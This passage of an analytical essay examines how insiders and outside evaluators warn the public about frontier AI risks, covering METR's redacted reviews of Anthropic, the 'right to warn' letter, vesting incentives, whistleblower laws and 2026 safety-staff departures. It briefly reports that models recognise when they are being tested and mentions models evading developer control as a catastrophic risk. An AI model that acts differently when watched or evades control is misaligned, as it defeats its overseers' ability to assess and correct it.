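In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. They wrote the review before the embedded arrangement began, using a private version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted anything in the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

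An outsider who had read only the public document would have been too optimistic. But readers of the review have to rely on METR's judgement of examples they can't see.

The problem was larger the following month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason if speed is the danger, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives other experts more reason to want to examine it.

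Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against settling for such an arrangement. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) said that outside scientists struggle to take part in discussions of safety standards because they know so much less than the companies. Their incentives also differ from those of employees, since a catastrophe would harm them but they would gain far less from going faster. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well. Cotra accepted that some redaction was unavoidable. But she thought companies could not yet make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify, so producing public evidence was more urgent than checking the claims.

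Evaluators seem to help outsiders learn things sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this just over 16 weeks after 15 July, but only three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team. Much of the delay probably came from lack of access rather than the difficulty of the question, although METR could also build on its review of an earlier risk report.

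In the two-rate model, embedded evaluators add a third source of warnings. In the earlier secret case, the invented rates were 0.2 warnings a year from insiders and 0.1 from outsiders, so the average wait was 3.3 years. If evaluators could publish everything and gave three warnings a year, the total rate would be 3.3 a year and the average wait would be less than four months. If limits on publication stopped four out of five of the evaluators' warnings, their rate would be 0.6 a year and the average wait would be 13 months. That is still much shorter than 3.3 years, but more than three times as long as the wait without those limits.

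Transluce's rule prevents it from publishing results about internal-only models. A rule like this would have the most effect if companies kept their strongest models internal, as some of Mills's sources want.

### Contracts and the right to warn

OpenAI's contracts once gave former employees a strong reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and that people who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether so few former employees criticised OpenAI because they were satisfied with the company or because they had signed the agreement.

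Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and had not known about them. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested (fully earned) equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise.

The "right to warn" letter followed in June, signed by 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers argued that AI companies knew a great deal about what their systems could do and where their safeguards fell short, but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it mainly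 covers illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

They asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former employees could discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
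- If other channels failed, companies would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public.

The fourth principle is the most controversial because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and might be wrong. The letter asked people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and to use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. A fixed rule against disclosure has a drawback too, because a company could then stop employees from disclosing any danger by declaring it confidential. The embedded evaluators of 2026 partly meet the second principle, but an employee who has to tell OpenAI before talking to them in depth is not anonymous.

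### Shares that vest later

The prospect of a large payout can keep staff from criticizing their employer even when no contract forbids it. AI companies pay partly in shares, which usually vest in stages, and people who leave give up whatever has not vested.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a new researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, except that nothing vests until she has stayed six months. If she resigns after four months, she leaves with nothing, but two more months would have earned her $500,000. If she resigns after two years, she keeps $2 million and gives up another $2 million. At every stage, the schedule rewards her for postponing a warning, though it doesn't require her to stay silent forever. Because the technology changes every few months, a postponed warning may be about a model that is already out of date.

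Anthropic's sale of shares to the public on 19 November 2026 raised the financial stakes of speaking out for its employees. The company sold the shares at $83, and the Associated Press reported that they rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. An employee with shares worth $1 million at the offer price would have had $1.17 million after the first day and about $1.45 million on 4 December.

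Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a critic may worry about not being invited. Once the company is publicly listed and any initial ban on selling has expired, former employees can sell without its permission. A listing therefore makes people with vested shares more secure. It also makes unvested shares more valuable, which gives newer staff a stronger reason to stay.

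Fear for the share price probably matters less, because one employee's warning is unlikely to move it much. A warning might still strain relations with colleagues who have most of their savings in the company.

### Dangers that are legal

The signers of the "right to warn" letter had identified a real gap in the law. Legislators have since filled part of it.

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Whom they can tell | Lawful but dangerous conduct |
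|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | Covered, if it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| EU whistleblowing directive, applied to the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors and others | Employer and authorities, and in some cases the public | Covered only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules |
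| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Employer, federal regulators and Congress | Would cover failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

SB 53 is the clearest advance because employees do not have to show that the company broke a law to be protected. But the danger they report must be a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. The act also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to keep the people who use it informed.

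SB 53's special whistleblower protection would not have applied to Jacob Coxon, who worked on how to train models before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, unless his duties also included managing safety risks. Employees in California whom it does not cover can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also does not list journalists, the public or outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so it does not protect a safety researcher for confiding in METR.

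European law gives more protection to people who go public. They are covered if the employer and the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe that the public faces an imminent danger. But the report has to concern a breach of EU rules or conduct that defeats their purpose. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger can itself be a breach. However, the act mostly applies to models that companies put on the European market. It may not cover a model that OpenAI uses only in San Francisco, so an engineer who reports a danger from that model may not be protected.

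The American bill would protect more people than SB 53, including contractors, and employers could not make them sign away its protections. But it wouldn't cover social media posts either. Under all three laws, a vague fear about where the technology is heading is much harder to report than a specific failure.

Anthropic's listing also gives its staff the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for reporting fraud, and Nolan notes that companies must describe their risks to investors before they sell shares. An Anthropic employee who knew that the company had understated a danger when informing shareholders could report the misstatement under the Act. The protection would not apply to a warning about a danger the company had described accurately, because there would be no misstatement to report.

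### Resigning, agreeing and being dismissed

Coxon is the best-known person to have left an AI company over safety in 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, only the last four months of them at Anthropic. In September he posted that both companies were racing to build AI that could improve itself, and that neither was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed they needed to build such AI before someone less careful did.

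His warning offered limited inside evidence. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but feared it would do so later. He did describe models recognising when they are being tested as a daily fact of the work. His most informative claim, reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, was that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate language for the press but express fear in private, which an outsider could hardly find out.

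Two Anthropic employees publicly confirmed much of this without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

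Marks's remark is the opposite of what Richard Feynman found at NASA, where managers were far more confident than engineers. It also seems to conflict with Mills's report two months later, in which several employees of frontier companies complained that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The two accounts could both be true if senior researchers are more worried than junior ones and executives are less worried, or if the companies differ. Both are impressions, and a confidential survey of staff by rank would be better evidence than either.

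The confirmation made Coxon harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the fears of "the very people building this technology" when he promised a bill to pause AI development. Sanders could have read about the same dangers in 2014, but after the three spoke, he could expect others to take them more seriously.

Coxon is a better example of someone secure enough to speak than of the predicted newcomer who speaks because he has little to lose, provided that security includes being able to manage without a particular job. He owned no Anthropic shares, but he resigned two months before his first ones would have vested, so someone guided only by money would have waited. He also still held equity in OpenAI, which his warning could only hurt, and he had skills that other employers wanted.

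Hubinger fits the prediction about secure people more simply. He led a team, and his company had already endorsed the July letter. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling on the industry to slow down. Hubinger kept his job, which is encouraging, but he gave an opinion about the future and criticized the company's plans without revealing confidential evidence. His case can't show what would happen to a junior employee who published a test result.

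OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in early October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. He said the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked.

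OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how all three handled information, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company held to that position after the three published a joint letter. Nobody outside the company can say who is right without the evidence. Whether or not OpenAI had good grounds in these three cases, the cautious course for remaining employees is to have fewer conversations with evaluators if they don't know which ones are safe. The three also wrote in their letter that they feared the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That did not happen, and METR was among the four assessors announced in November.

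The three published their letter only after losing their jobs, by which time OpenAI had already used its main punishment against them. Their case fits the prediction that people speak when they have little left to lose, although their employer put them in that position.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's rank fits the prediction about secure people. His job also matters because he had helped decide how OpenAI described its risks to the public and could judge what the descriptions left out, but he conveyed little of that knowledge by calling the culture "broken".

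Daniel Kokotajlo fits neither prediction. He worked on AI governance at OpenAI for about two years and left in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. He did not have to give up the equity, because OpenAI backed down after the terms became public, though people often say he forfeited it. When he made the decision he had a great deal to lose and little protection, so moral conviction better explains his case. It also predicted reporting among the US federal employees whom Dungan and colleagues studied.

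These accounts cover only people who spoke. They would not include a colleague who had the same fears but decided to wait for the next vesting date, and there could be many such colleagues or very few.

### Whether worried people should leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio is a university professor and one of the most cited scientists alive, so his position is as secure as anyone's in the field. He was asking other people to make a sacrifice that he would not share, although his advice could still be right.

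The main reason to leave is that safety staff may help the company more than they restrain it, because they make its products easier to sell and its promises easier to believe. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. That argument could justify building indefinitely, since there will nearly always be somebody less responsible. People who stay may also get used to things that would once have alarmed them, as the engineers did with the shuttle's damaged seals. And a resignation can itself be a warning, as Coxon's was.

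Staff can also now leave more easily without giving up safety work. METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months of 2026, and Bengio had founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop safer AI. A former employee could evaluate a frontier company from the inside, although under Anthropic's conditions they would first have to sell any shares in that company.

Those who favour staying can point out that a company carries on after its most worried employees leave. In the invented company where 36% of staff were very worried, the share would drop to 22% if half of those people left and nobody replaced them. The people running the next test would then be less inclined, on average, to see a problem in an ambiguous result. Hirschman worried about losing the best critics first in this way. The loss would be smaller if so many scarce researchers left together that the company had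 to slow down. But that requires coordination, and each researcher would know that a rival might hire any who changed their minds.

Embedded evaluation gives safety-minded people another reason to stay. An evaluator needs someone inside who knows where to look and is willing to explain what went wrong, which was Korbak's role at OpenAI. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If all the safety-minded employees had left, METR could have the same formal access and learn much less from it.

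Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down or "call for different conditions". He clearly wanted them to call for change, which they could do without resigning. For some purposes, staying may be better. People who leave can speak more freely, but their knowledge quickly goes out of date. Coxon could describe the models Anthropic had in early September, but he had been gone for more than two months when Mills reported in November on models that staff thought too dangerous to release. The people who could tell her about those models were mostly those who had stayed or still had friends inside.
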